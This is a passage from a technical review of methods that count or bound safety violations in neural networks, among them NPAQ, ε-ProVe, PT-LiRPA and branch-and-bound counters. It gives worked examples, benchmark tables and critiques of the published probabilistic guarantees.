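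The solver is not always necessary, though, and is most useful when violations are rare. The parity constraints are linear equations in the bits, so a computer can solve them by Gaussian elimination to list every input in a cell. If the violation rate is 2%, a cell with 50 violations has about 2,500 inputs, and running the network on each one is enough. The method then amounts to random sampling with points that are only pairwise independent. If the rate is one in a trillion, a cell with 50 violations has about 50 trillion inputs, and a solver is the only practical way to find the violations.

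### NPAQ and binarized networks

Baluta and colleagues applied hashing counters to neural networks in a tool called NPAQ. It works on binarized networks, in which the weights between neurons are +1 or −1 and each hidden neuron has only two possible outputs. Such a neuron reduces to a rule about how many of its inputs are on. In one example, a neuron with three inputs and several real-valued training constants switches on if at least 1.065 inputs are on, which means at least two of the three because the count must be a whole number.

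Turning these rules into clauses requires helper variables, which can distort the count. For example, the rule that two bits must both be on has one solution, but its encoding has two because one helper variable can take either value. NPAQ avoids this double counting by using projected counting, which counts only the distinct settings of the input bits. Baluta and colleagues proved that their encoding preserves the number of inputs, so ApproxMC's guarantee applies to the network itself.

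The tests of NPAQ covered 84 networks with one to three hidden layers and between 4,692 and 53,010 parameters. Some classified handwritten digits, reduced to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, and others predicted income from 66 binary features. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, NPAQ solved 1,025 of 1,056 formulas (97.1%) within 24 hours each. The running time depended little on the share of inputs that counted as solutions. Of the 31 failures, 27 involved the largest type of network.

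Greater accuracy required much more computing time. The table gives running times in hours for three formulas that count how often a predicted income rises above $50,000 when one feature of a person changes.

| ε | δ | Marital status | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.79 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 22.48 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | over 24 | 14.68 | 15.48 |

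Reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 made counting take about 16 times as long on average. This is roughly what the threshold formula predicts, since the threshold rises 18-fold, from 72 to about 1,300 solutions. The estimates changed by at most about 10%, so ApproxMC at ε = 0.8 seems to be much more accurate than its guarantee.

The benchmark is weaker evidence that hashing is needed. In 960 of the 1,056 formulas, the task was to count the misclassified images within a few flipped pixels of a given image. For 600 of these, which allow at most two flips, a 100-pixel image has only 5,051 variants. The largest case, with exactly five flips, has about 75 million. A computer can run a small network on all the variants in any of these cases and get the exact count. The other 96 formulas have up to 2⁶⁶ or 2⁹⁶ inputs, far too many to test one by one. But for the 60 of these that concern attacks with a hidden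 trigger, the lowest share of matching inputs that Baluta and colleagues report is 0.15%, or about one in 670, which random sampling would find quickly. They are right that sampling breaks down for rare events, but few of their tests involve events that rare.

### A faster counter for binarized networks

Clauses are a clumsy way to describe a binarized network because a few hundred neurons can produce millions of them. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) modified CryptoMiniSat and ApproxMC to handle each neuron's rule directly. For every neuron, the solver tracks how many inputs are on and how many are undecided. When these counts determine the neuron's output, or the output determines the remaining inputs, the solver fills in the missing values.

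The new counter was tested on the 960 robustness formulas from NPAQ's benchmark, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. It certified 827 of its counts, meaning that it produced a record that lets a separate program confirm the count. The earlier clause-based counter certified at most 41. On the formulas that both tools certified, the new counter was reported to be 218 times faster, including the time to produce and check the certificates.

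Most of this gap comes from the certificates, which are enormous in the older tool because they have to record the values of all the helper variables. Without certificates, the new counter solved 868 formulas, standard ApproxMC solved 770, and an exact counter called Ganak solved 424. Treating neurons directly is a clear improvement, but someone who only wants the count gains much less than the factor of 218 suggests.

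### From binarized networks to ReLU networks

A count for a binarized network is sound if that network is the one in use, but it is not a count for the real-valued network it replaces, because binarizing a network changes which inputs are violations. In the small ReLU network from the first section, the violations are the points where x₂ is less than 0.8·x₁, or 40% of the square. If we replace each weight by its sign and each ReLU by an on-off step, the violations become the points where x₂ is less than x₁, or 50%. Reducing the inputs to single bits as well leaves only the four corners of the square, one of which is a violation, or 25%. In practice, developers train networks in binarized form instead of rounding the weights afterwards, but the result is still a different function with its own violations, so an accuracy guarantee for its count does not apply to the real-valued network.

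Hashing counters for the violations of ReLU networks are hard to find, although nothing in the theory rules them out. Yang and colleagues write that quantitative verification is out of reach for more general classes of networks than binarized ones. CountingProVe is a counterexample, but its guarantee is weaker than ApproxMC's. Two other works come close to a hashing counter for ReLU violations. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) cites the research on parity constraints, but it concerns the number of linear regions, the pieces of the domain on which a ReLU network is a linear function. *QuantifyML* (2021) avoids the restriction to binary inputs by translating a trained model into a C program and then into a Boolean formula, and counting the inputs that satisfy the formula.

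*Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (Shaw and Meel, 2025) presents pact, a more general hashing counter. Pact accepts formulas that mix bits with real or floating-point numbers and has the same two-sided guarantee as ApproxMC. However, it counts only the settings of the discrete variables for which some choice of the continuous ones satisfies the formula. One could write a ReLU network in this form, with bits encoding inputs on a grid and real numbers representing the neurons, and pact would then estimate the number of violations on the grid. If the inputs were continuous, pact could count the small boxes that contain at least one violation, but it couldn't measure what share of each box is unsafe, so the result would overstate the volume of violations.

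Shaw and Meel did not test pact on neural networks. On 3,119 general problems with a limit of one hour each, pact with parity constraints solved 456, compared with 83 for the previous best tool. They also tried two versions with hash functions based on multiplication, which need fewer constraints because each one divides the inputs into more than two parts. These versions solved only 33 and 40 problems because multiplication is hard for the solver. On 64 problems where the exact count was available, the parity version had an average error of 3% and a maximum of 26%, while the guarantee allows an error of up to 80%.

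These results suggest that speed might be a bigger obstacle than accuracy for ReLU networks. Shaw and Meel included only problems that the solver could find a first solution to within 5 seconds, and pact still failed on 85% of them. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN took about 8 seconds to find one violation of φ2. At that rate, listing 50 violations in each of nine cells would take about an hour, even if the parity constraints did not slow the verifier.

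## ε-ProVe: samples decide each region of a search tree

ε-ProVe calls no complete verifier. It splits the domain into regions as the exact counter does, but instead of proving that a region is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, it runs the network on a few thousand random points. If all the points are safe, ε-ProVe accepts the region as safe. If all of them are violations, it labels the region unsafe. If the points are mixed, it cuts the region in two and tests both pieces, down to a minimum size.

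Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proposed ε-ProVe in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024. They mainly wanted to find the safe regions themselves, because a list of safe boxes narrows down the inputs on which the network needs retraining. An engineer who knows only that the violation rate is 2% can't locate the violations. Listing the safe regions exactly is at least as hard as counting, because anyone with the list can add up the volumes, so ε-ProVe returns an approximate list.

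### The algorithm

The user chooses the number of samples n and the shortest side ε that a region may have. (This ε has nothing to do with the tolerance of the hashing counters.) ε-ProVe first adds a node to the network that combines the outputs into one number, which is at least 0 exactly when the input is safe. It then starts with the whole domain:

1. Draw n points in the region, uniformly and independently, and record the smallest and largest output.
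2. If the smallest output is at least 0, add the region to the safe list.
3. If the largest output is below 0, add the region to the unsafe list.
4. Otherwise, cut the region in two and test each piece in the same way. If the region has already reached the minimum size, drop it.

In their experiments, Marzari and colleagues set the minimum size by allowing at most 18 successive cuts. Dropped regions do not go on the safe list, so stopping early can make the list incomplete but cannot add violations to it.

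In the example network from the first section, the violations fill the triangle where x₂ is less than 0.8·x₁. If ε-ProVe always cuts regions in half and alternates between the two inputs, 18 rounds of cuts divide the unit square into 512 × 512 boxes. The border passes through about 820 boxes, or 0.3% of the square. Roughly half of that area is safe, so ε-ProVe would return about 59.8% of the square, close to the true safe rate of 60%.

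Some accepted boxes may still contain violations. If an unsafe corner fills 0.1% of a box, 3,500 random points will all miss the corner about 3% of the time.

### How many samples a region needs

The sample size comes from a result on tolerance limits that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. If we draw n values from any continuous distribution, then with probability 1 − Rⁿ at least a share R of the distribution lies above the smallest value drawn. Here the values are the network's outputs on random points in the region. If the smallest output is at least 0, then at least a share R of the region is safe, with confidence 1 − Rⁿ.

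A direct argument also bounds the chance of wrongly accepting a region. The coverage fraction R is the minimum share of an accepted region that is guaranteed to be safe. If less than that share of a region is safe, each random point is safe with probability below R, so all n points are safe, and the region is wrongly accepted, with probability below Rⁿ.

For R = 99.5% and a failure probability δ of 0.1%, 0.995ⁿ must be at most 0.001, which takes about 1,380 samples. If the guarantee must hold for 10,000 regions at once, each region can have only about a ten-thousandth of that failure probability, and n rises to about 3,220. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500. The next table extends the calculation to 524,287 regions, the most that 18 levels of cuts can produce.

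| Regions that must all satisfy the guarantee | Samples each, R = 99.5% | Samples each, R = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,380 | 6,910 |
| 10,000 | 3,220 | 16,110 |
| 524,287 | 4,010 | 20,070 |

Adding regions increases n only slightly, because n grows with the logarithm of their number. Raising R to allow a fifth as many violations takes five times as many samples. The formula does not include the number of inputs or the size of the network, although both affect how many regions ε-ProVe has to test.

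### From safe regions to a violation rate

The total volume V of the accepted regions, as a share of the domain, is not itself a lower bound on the safe rate, because each region may contain some violations. If every accepted region is at least R safe, the safe rate is at least R × V, and so

violation rate ≤ 1 − R × V.

For ACAS Xu network 2_1 and property φ2, ε-ProVe returned 97.47% of the domain as safe. With R = 99.5%, the violation rate is at most 1 − 0.995 × 0.9747, or about 3.0%. The same calculation gives bounds for other networks, which can be compared with CountingProVe's intervals. Marzari's thesis lists the ACAS Xu intervals in full. The violation rates in the second column are exact for the two-input network and come from one million random samples for the others, except for network 3_3, which a verifier proved safe.

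| Network | Violation rate | Upper bound from ε-ProVe | CountingProVe interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, two inputs | 55.22% | 56.5% | 54.13% to 57.5% |
| ACAS Xu 2_1, φ2 | 0.75% | 3.0% | 0.45% to 5.01% |
| ACAS Xu 2_7, φ2 | 2.65% | 4.8% | 2.35% to 5.22% |
| ACAS Xu 5_8, φ2 | 2.26% | 5.3% | 1.96% to 4.65% |
| ACAS Xu 3_3, φ2 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% to 2.54% |

Both methods have published results for 33 networks on φ2. ε-ProVe's upper bound is lower than CountingProVe's on 29 of them, and it took less than half a minute per network instead of about four hours. CountingProVe spent part of that time on a lower bound. Marzari and colleagues report only the safe volume for ε-ProVe, which gives no lower bound, but the algorithm could supply one. By the same reasoning, the violation rate is at least R times the volume of the regions labelled unsafe.

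The upper bound can't fall below 1 − R (0.5% here), however well the search goes. It is also pessimistic when there are many regions, because it assumes that each one contains as many violations as the guarantee allows.

### The safety guarantee

The main theorem about ε-ProVe makes two promises, which both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The first is about safety: in each accepted region, violations make up at most a share 1 − R. The number of samples must satisfy

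n ≥ log(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)) / log R,

where m is at least the number of regions on the safe list and at least the number on the unsafe list.

This correction counts too few regions. The proof treats the accepted regions as if they were chosen before any sampling, but ε-ProVe accepted them because they passed the test. Any tested region that should fail could pass by luck, so the correction has to cover every region tested.

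For example, suppose violations are scattered so evenly that every region is just under 99.5% safe, and ε-ProVe makes up to seven successive cuts. It then has 255 regions to test and should accept none of them. If we set m to 10, which is far more regions than it is likely to accept, the formula gives 1,838 samples for a stated confidence of 99.9%. But each region has about one chance in 10,000 of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of the 255 passes is about 2.5%, which is 25 times the stated failure probability of 0.1%.

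With 3,500 samples, a region that is less than 99.5% safe passes with a probability of at most 2.4 in 100 million. Multiplying this by the 524,287 regions in a full tree of 18 levels gives a failure probability of at most 1.3%, so the guaranteed confidence is 98.7% instead of 99.9%. Increasing the number of samples per region from 3,500 to about 4,010 would restore 99.9%. These figures follow from R, n and the depth of the tree, but are not in the paper.

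Actual runs test far fewer regions than a full tree has. On ACAS Xu 2_1, ε-ProVe accepted 2,462 regions and left 2.53% of the domain. If every cut had halved its region, that remainder would contain at most about 6,600 regions of the smallest size, and the run would have tested about 18,000 regions. The failure probability would then be about 0.04%, within the 0.1% that Marzari and colleagues state. They also mention setting m to the largest possible number of splits. This would nearly solve the problem, because a tree has at most about twice as many regions as splits, but they chose their 3,500 samples by assuming at most 10,000 regions.

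### The coverage guarantee

The second guarantee is a lower bound on how much of the safe volume ε-ProVe finds. Suppose the safe inputs can be divided into boxes whose sides are all at least k × ε long, with k at least 3. Then the volume of the accepted regions is at least ((k − 2)/k)^d times the true safe volume, where d is the number of input dimensions. The factor arises because fitting the boxes to a grid with step ε can remove up to one step from each end of every side.

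ε-ProVe can miss a safe box on the grid only if it labels as unsafe a larger region containing that box. To rule this out, the theorem requires R to be greater than 1 minus the volume of the smallest region. The published experiments don't meet this condition. They use R = 99.5%, so 1 − R is 0.5%, about 1,300 times the volume of the smallest region after 18 halvings, which is 1/262,144 of the domain, or 0.0004%. With this R, the condition holds for at most seven halvings. For 18 halvings, R would have to exceed 99.9996%, which would require about 4.2 million samples per region instead of 3,500.

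The condition matters because a small safe area is easy to miss. For example, a two-input network might be unsafe everywhere except in a square three grid steps wide, which covers 9 of the 262,144 smallest boxes. The theorem's formula would guarantee that ε-ProVe finds at least a ninth of this square. But there is an 89% probability that the first 3,500 samples all miss it, in which case ε-ProVe labels the whole domain unsafe and returns nothing.

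The guarantee would be weak for networks with more inputs even if R were high enough. When 18 cuts are spread over five inputs, each input's range is only about 12 grid steps long, so k is at most 12 and the guaranteed share is at most (10/12)⁵, or about 40%. With 22 inputs, 18 cuts are too few to divide every input once, so no box can be three steps long on every side and the theorem gives no guarantee.

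The paper doesn't include these calculations either. Marzari's thesis repeats the theorem and its proof unchanged, including the two gaps. However, the measured coverage is much better than the guaranteed coverage. ε-ProVe returned more than 95% of the domain on every ACAS Xu network in the tests. The safety guarantee has a sound basis once the correction covers all tested regions, but the evidence for coverage is experimental.

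### Results

Marzari and colleagues ran ε-ProVe on a PC with an Apple M2 chip, with R = 99.5%, δ = 0.1% and 3,500 samples per region. The first three networks they tested were the two-input ones on which CountingProVe took 34 to 45 minutes.

| Network | Accepted regions | Safe rate from ε-ProVe | Reference safe rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, two inputs (20) | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
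| Random, two inputs (56) | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% | 0.3 s |
| Random, two inputs (68) | 252 | 31.07% | 31.72% | 0.3 s |
| Robot navigation 1 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |
| Robot navigation 3 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% | 75.5 s |
| ACAS Xu 2_1, φ2 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 s |
| ACAS Xu 4_9, φ2 | 601 | 99.62% | 99.85% | 4.3 s |
| ACAS Xu 5_8, φ2 | 2,357 | 95.15% | 97.74% | 27.5 s |

The reference rates for the two-input networks come from the exact counter. These safe rates and the violation rates in the CountingProVe paper don't quite add up to 100%. One pair, 79.1% safe and 20.78% unsafe, totals 99.88%, and the other two are also slightly short. Presumably the exact counter left some tiny mixed regions undecided along the border. The remaining reference rates are estimates from random samples.

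The two navigation networks each have 22 inputs and choose actions for a robot that has no map. The property is that the robot must not pick a certain action in a dangerous situation, such as when an obstacle is straight ahead. Marzari and colleagues write that ε-ProVe took at most half a minute on every model, but it took 61 and 76 seconds on these two.

Over all 42 tests, ε-ProVe's safe rate averaged 1.27% below the reference rate, in relative terms. Five tests were on networks with no known violations, where ε-ProVe accepted the whole domain after one round of samples. The average counts these five as zero difference, and excluding them raises it to 1.44%.

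The error is much larger as a proportion of the violation rate. On ACAS Xu 2_1, about 0.75% of the domain is unsafe, but ε-ProVe left 2.53% out of its list of safe regions, more than three times as much. The list still shows where most of the safe inputs are, but most of what it leaves out is also safe, so the omitted regions are a poor guide to where the violations are.

### Where to cut

The time and the number of regions depend heavily on where ε-ProVe cuts. Marzari and colleagues compared five rules, and Marzari's thesis adds the safe rates for the two random ones. On ACAS Xu 2_1 the results were:

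| Input to cut | Position of the cut | Accepted regions | Safe rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest side | Median of the safe samples | 3,540 | 97.32% | 29.1 s |
| Longest side | Mean of the safe samples | 1,613 | 97.24% | 39 s |
| Random | Median of the safe samples | 22,853 | 83% | 4 min 20 s |
| Random | Mean of the safe samples | 31,515 | 78.09% | 5 min |
| Input that best separates safe from unsafe samples | Where it separates them best | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s |

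The last rule might cut just beyond the highest safe sample, so that one piece contains only violations. It needs no extra runs of the network, since ε-ProVe has already tested the samples. Marzari and colleagues used this rule for their main results. Choosing the input at random wastes many of the 18 cuts on inputs that do not help separate safe points from violations. On one of the navigation networks, both random rules took more than five minutes.

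The safety guarantee holds for any of these rules as long as each region gets fresh samples. The coverage guarantee assumes that each split halves the region, or at least that each piece keeps some fixed fraction of it. Choosing the split that best separates the samples doesn't ensure this, because it may cut off a very thin slice.

### An exact check of the accepted regions

Marzari and colleagues also ran an exact counter on each of the 252 regions that ε-ProVe had accepted for one of the two-input networks. They found no violations in 250 regions and violation rates of 0.031% and 0.0488% in the other two.

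They compare these rates with a limit of 0.05%, but the limit should be 1 − R, which is 0.5%. The thesis repeats the error. The regions pass under either limit. The two regions are tiny, and their violations add up to about five billionths of the domain. The bound (1 − R) × V is extremely conservative for this network, since it allows violations inside accepted regions to make up as much as 0.16% of the domain.

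The smaller of the two regions covers 0.000008% of the domain, about a fiftieth of what 18 halvings would leave, so the coverage condition on R is even further from being met than the calculation with equal halves suggests.

The check is good evidence that this network's accepted regions are almost entirely safe. But it covers one run on a network with only two inputs, so it can't confirm the 99.9% confidence.

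### RF-ProVe: fewer and larger regions

In his thesis, Marzari acknowledges that a single search tree often returns very many regions. In complex cases, these regions can fill the computer's memory, and thousands of small boxes are hard to interpret or to use when a system needs to return to a safe state.

RF-ProVe (Random Forest-Property Verifier) is meant to produce a more compact list. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each fitted to a different random resample of the data. Every leaf is a box, so a forest offers many alternative boxes, while ε-ProVe can use only the pieces left by its earlier cuts. RF-ProVe also relies on Wilks's result, and its guarantees concern the purity of each region (the share of it that has the desired property) and the coverage of the whole set.

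### PT-LiRPA: sampled bounds inside a verifier

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, which instead keeps the verifier but replaces some of its internal calculations with sampling. It answers the yes-or-no question for a region and does not return a count.

The verifiers it builds on, including α,β-CROWN, calculate a range for the weighted sum that enters each ReLU. If the range includes zero, the ReLU can be in either mode, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. The wider the range, the further apart the lines must be. The verifier then combines the lines layer by layer into a linear function that never exceeds the network's output. Because the function is linear, its minimum over a box is easy to find, and if that minimum is positive, the region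 is safe.

The calculated ranges are often too wide because they ignore how neurons depend on each other. In the paper's example, x₁ runs from −2 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 3. The first layer computes a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), which is at most 7, and b = ReLU(4x₂ − 3x₁), which is at most 18. A neuron in the next layer computes 4a − 2b, and interval arithmetic gives it a range of −36 to 28. Reaching 28 would require a to be 7 while b is 0, but a is 7 only at the input (2, 3), where b is 6. The true maximum is 22.

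PT-LiRPA runs the network on random inputs and uses the smallest and largest values it observes. With 10,000 samples, it found a maximum of about 21.9 for this neuron. The narrower ranges improved the lower bound on the network's output from −42 to −34.4, close to the exact minimum of −33.

### Two guarantees for PT-LiRPA

A sampled range can be too narrow, so the resulting bound may be wrong for some inputs. The first guarantee applies Wilks's result to each of the m neurons: with probability 1 − δ, the bound on the output holds for at least a share R of the region. The neurons have to divide both δ and 1 − R among themselves, which makes this expensive. Each needs about

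log(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)) / log(1 − (1 − R)/m)

samples. Marzari and colleagues state that 10,000 samples are enough for the small example with R = 99.9% and 99% confidence, but their formula gives about 24,000 for each of its four hidden neurons.

Like ε-ProVe's guarantee, this one leaves room for violations in a small part of the region. The second guarantee is meant to cover every input. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, to estimate how far the true minimum lies below the smallest sampled value. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest values, PT-LiRPA extends the range downwards by

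(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where p is a chosen error probability and a describes how the smallest few thousand or tens of thousands of values thin out. It extends the upper end in the same way. Each range then contains all possible values with probability at least 1 − 2p, and by the union bound all m ranges are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp.

This result is weaker than Wilks's. Wilks's formula is exact for any sample size and any continuous distribution, while the new one assumes that the lowest values follow a particular mathematical form, which they approach only as the sample grows. For ReLU networks, the argument also requires first fixing the mode of every ReLU.

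The assumption can fail badly when there are many inputs. For example, a neuron might add up 784 pixels, each of which can vary by 0.05 in either direction. The sum can change by up to 39.2, but only if every pixel moves the full 0.05 in the same direction. In 350,000 random samples, most of the changes cancel out, and the sum typically stays within about 4 of its starting value. The samples then cover about a tenth of the true range, and nothing in them indicates how much is missing.

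The choice of p is also a problem. Marzari and colleagues measured the extensions with p = 0.01 on networks with at least 1,024 neurons, and found that they averaged about 8% of the smallest sampled value. But with m = 1,024, the confidence bound 1 − 2mp is negative, so it guarantees nothing. For 99% confidence, p would have to be about 2,000 times smaller, which would make the extensions at least 2,000 times larger. They state that later experiments satisfied the 99% condition, but this is hard to reconcile with the tight bounds they report for networks of this size.

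When PT-LiRPA can't decide a region, it splits the problem and draws new samples for every part. The stated confidence covers the ranges for one part, not all the parts together. ε-ProVe's safety guarantee has the same kind of gap. A counter that used PT-LiRPA instead of a complete verifier would have to divide its failure probability among all the regions and, within each region, among all the neurons.

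The final bound can be correct even if ranges inside the network are wrong, because the last step still minimises a linear function over the whole box, including its corners. In a test on one image, PT-LiRPA's output ranges contained the exact ranges for all ten outputs and were narrower than those from α-CROWN, a verifier that doesn't use sampling.

### Results for PT-LiRPA

One set of tests measured how much each pixel of an image can change while a method still certifies the network's answer. Averaged over ten images per network, PT-LiRPA certified changes 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as the verifier CROWN did. It also outperformed two other probabilistic methods in most cases, certifying changes up to 3.31 times as large as one and up to 2.26 times as large as the other. The exception was a seven-layer image classifier, on which randomized smoothing certified changes about a third larger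 than PT-LiRPA did. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input and analyses the resulting answers.

Marzari and colleagues also added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and ran it on problems from an international verification competition.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN: safe, unsafe, undecided | Time | With PT-LiRPA: safe, unsafe, undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, φ3 | 42, 3, 0 | 26 s | 42, 3, 0 | 16 s |
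| Two-input lattice networks | 15, 17, 0 | 90 s | 15, 17, 0 | 92 s |
| Images with uneven brightness | 69, 1, 2 | 1,554 s | 71, 1, 0 | 409 s |
| Small photographs | 15, 3, 6 | 1,430 s | 21, 3, 0 | 426 s |

In the earlier image tests, sampling added less than half a second per network, even with 350,000 samples, because a graphics card can process them together. Marzari and colleagues describe the loss of confidence from sampling as 0.01%, but at their setting of 99% it is 1%.

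On the first two benchmarks, PT-LiRPA gave the same totals as the complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, which is some evidence that its answers are reliable. On the other two, it declared eight more cases safe. α,β-CROWN had run out of time on those eight, so the comparison can't show whether the new answers are correct.

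## Certified bounds without a failure probability

Bounds from CountingProVe, hashing counters and ε-ProVe all have a small chance of being false, and these chances add up over many uses. For example, CountingProVe produces an interval with 98.4% confidence. If it produced one for each of the 36 ACAS Xu networks to which φ2 applies, the confidence that all 36 are correct would be only about 57%. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) argues that bounds that hold with certainty are preferable in high-risk applications.

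A branch-and-bound counter can supply such bounds. It splits the domain as the exact counter does, but keeps running totals of the volumes proved safe, proved unsafe and still undecided. The violation rate is at least the unsafe volume and at most the unsafe volume plus the undecided volume. Apart from rounding errors, these bounds hold throughout the run, so the user can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough.

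### Three rounds by hand

In the example network from the first section, the violations fill the triangle where x₂ is less than 0.8·x₁, which covers 40% of the unit square. Suppose a counter cuts every undecided box into four equal boxes in each round. To settle a box, it uses interval arithmetic, which carries the smallest and largest possible values through the network layer by layer.

In the upper left quarter, x₁ runs from 0 to 0.5 and x₂ from 0.5 to 1. The first weighted sum, 5x₁ − x₂, is at most 2, and the second, 3x₂ − x₁, is at least 1. The output is therefore at least −2 + 3 × 1 = 1, which proves the quarter safe. The other three quarters contain both safe points and violations, so they go into the next round.

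| Round | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Interval for the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% to 75% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 18.75% | 43.75% | 18.75% to 62.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 28.1% | 21.9% | 28.1% to 50% |

The counter has examined 45 boxes by the end of the third round. The undecided boxes all touch the line x₂ = 0.8·x₁, and each later round roughly halves their total area.

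Interval arithmetic is exact for this network because raising x₁ can only lower the output through both hidden neurons, and raising x₂ can only increase it through both. The same input is therefore the worst case for both neurons. In larger networks, the computed ranges are usually too wide, as in the PT-LiRPA example, so the counter has to split boxes that are in fact entirely safe or unsafe.

### A faster exact counter

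Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, made the exact counter faster in two ways. The first is symbolic linear relaxation, which keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Instead of two numbers, every neuron carries two linear formulas in the inputs, one below its value and one above it. If a ReLU receives a weighted sum z that can range from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u, the method encloses it between two parallel lines:

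u/(u − ℓ) × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − ℓ) × (z − ℓ).

For example, let z run from −2 to 4, and let a later neuron compute ReLU(z) − z/2. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gives a range of −2 to 5. With the two lines, the result lies between z/6 and z/6 + 4/3, so it is between −0.33 and 2. The true range is 0 to 2.

The second change is to check all the regions on one level of the search tree at once on a graphics card, with a separate thread for each region. The linear formulas take more memory than plain ranges because each neuron needs a coefficient for every input. A layer of 50 neurons in an ACAS Xu network requires 500 numbers per region instead of 100.

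Marzari and colleagues call the resulting counter ProVe_SLR. They also used it inside CountingProVe to count the violations in each leaf. The table gives their timings on a desktop PC with an RTX 4070 Ti graphics card. The CountingProVe columns give only a lower bound on the violation rate, with at least 99% confidence.

| Network | ProVe_SLR | Original CountingProVe | CountingProVe with ProVe_SLR |
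|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 4_3, φ2 | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min | 1.32% in 2 h 4 min | 1.28% in 45 min |
| ACAS Xu 4_9, φ2 | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min | 0.093% in 2 h 23 min | 0.10% in 59 min |
| ACAS Xu 5_8, φ2 | 2.2% in 4 h 35 min | 1.96% in 2 h 10 min | 1.76% in 51 min |
| Robot 1, 9 inputs | 27.98% in 3 h 46 min | 26.47% in 2 h 17 min | 25.98% in 42 min |
| Robot 2, 9 inputs | 20.88% in 4 h 20 min | 19.73% in 2 h 31 min | 19.95% in 48 min |
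| Robot 3, 9 inputs | 25.62% in 3 h 12 min | 24.64% in 2 h 2 min | 24.26% in 47 min |
| Robot 4, 13 inputs | 22.13% in 5 h 41 min | 20.99% in 3 h 21 min | 21.24% in 1 h 30 min |

The basic exact counter did not finish within 24 hours on any of the seven networks. ProVe_SLR finished on all of them, but spent much of its time writing partial results to disk because it ran out of memory. CountingProVe became 2.2 to 3.3 times faster, mainly because a stronger exact counter can handle larger leaves, so each run needs fewer cuts.

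All 14 lower bounds are below the rates from ProVe_SLR, as they should be, but those rates may be slightly low. On network 5_8, a million random samples gave 2.26%, about four standard errors above ProVe_SLR's 2.2%. Unless the printed figure was truncated to one decimal, ProVe_SLR presumably stopped at some minimum box size and did not count the boxes still undecided. Reporting an interval instead of a single rate would show the volume of these boxes.

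### The most probable region first

Boetius, Leue and Sutter designed their algorithm to report an interval throughout the run. It weights each region by its probability under a chosen input distribution. With a uniform distribution this is the same as volume, but a user who knows how the inputs vary in practice can supply that distribution instead. The algorithm starts with the whole domain and repeats four steps:

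1. Select the undecided regions with the highest probability, since settling these would narrow the interval most.
2. Compute a range for the output over each one with CROWN, which uses linear bounds as symbolic linear relaxation does.
3. If the range lies wholly on one side of the safety threshold, add the region's probability to the safe or the unsafe total, and report the new interval.
4. Cut every other selected region in two.

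The choice of input to cut matters a great deal. One rule is to always cut the longest side. Another, called BaBSB, tries cutting each input, estimates the new output ranges with interval arithmetic, and picks the cut that brings one of the halves closest to a decision.

Boetius and colleagues proved that the two ends of the interval converge on the true rate. They first show that the algorithm eventually reaches any given region, because it either settles the regions ahead of that one or cuts them until the pieces are less probable than that one. If the rule also keeps cutting along every input, the undecided boxes shrink towards single points. CROWN's output range shrinks with the box, so around any point whose output is strictly above or below the threshold, the range eventually excludes the threshold and the algorithm settles the box. Only points whose output is exactly at the threshold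 can stay undecided, and the theorem assumes that these have zero probability.

BaBSB gave the best results in the tests, but the convergence theorem does not cover it because BaBSB might leave one input dimension unsplit indefinitely. Using the longest-side rule at every k-th level of the tree restores the convergence guarantee, and Boetius and colleagues found that this combination performed about as well. The interval is correct under any splitting rule.

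The algorithm was tested on the three ACAS Xu networks from the ProVe_SLR paper. Both it and ε-ProVe ran on the same older desktop computer, which had no graphics card.

| Network, property φ2 | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Upper bound from ε-ProVe (99.9% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 3.61% in 65 s |
| 4_9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.73% in 20 s |
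| 5_8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 4.52% in 57 s |

These results seriously weaken the case for CountingProVe. On network 5_8, CountingProVe's published interval is 1.96% to 4.65%, and a run took about four hours. Branch and bound gave a narrower interval in one minute, with no failure probability. After an hour, the branch-and-bound interval lay entirely inside CountingProVe's.

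The results against ε-ProVe are mixed. The certified upper bound was both tighter and faster to compute in 13 of 36 cases. ε-ProVe did much better on network 4_9, where the violation rate is very low, but it does not provide a lower bound.

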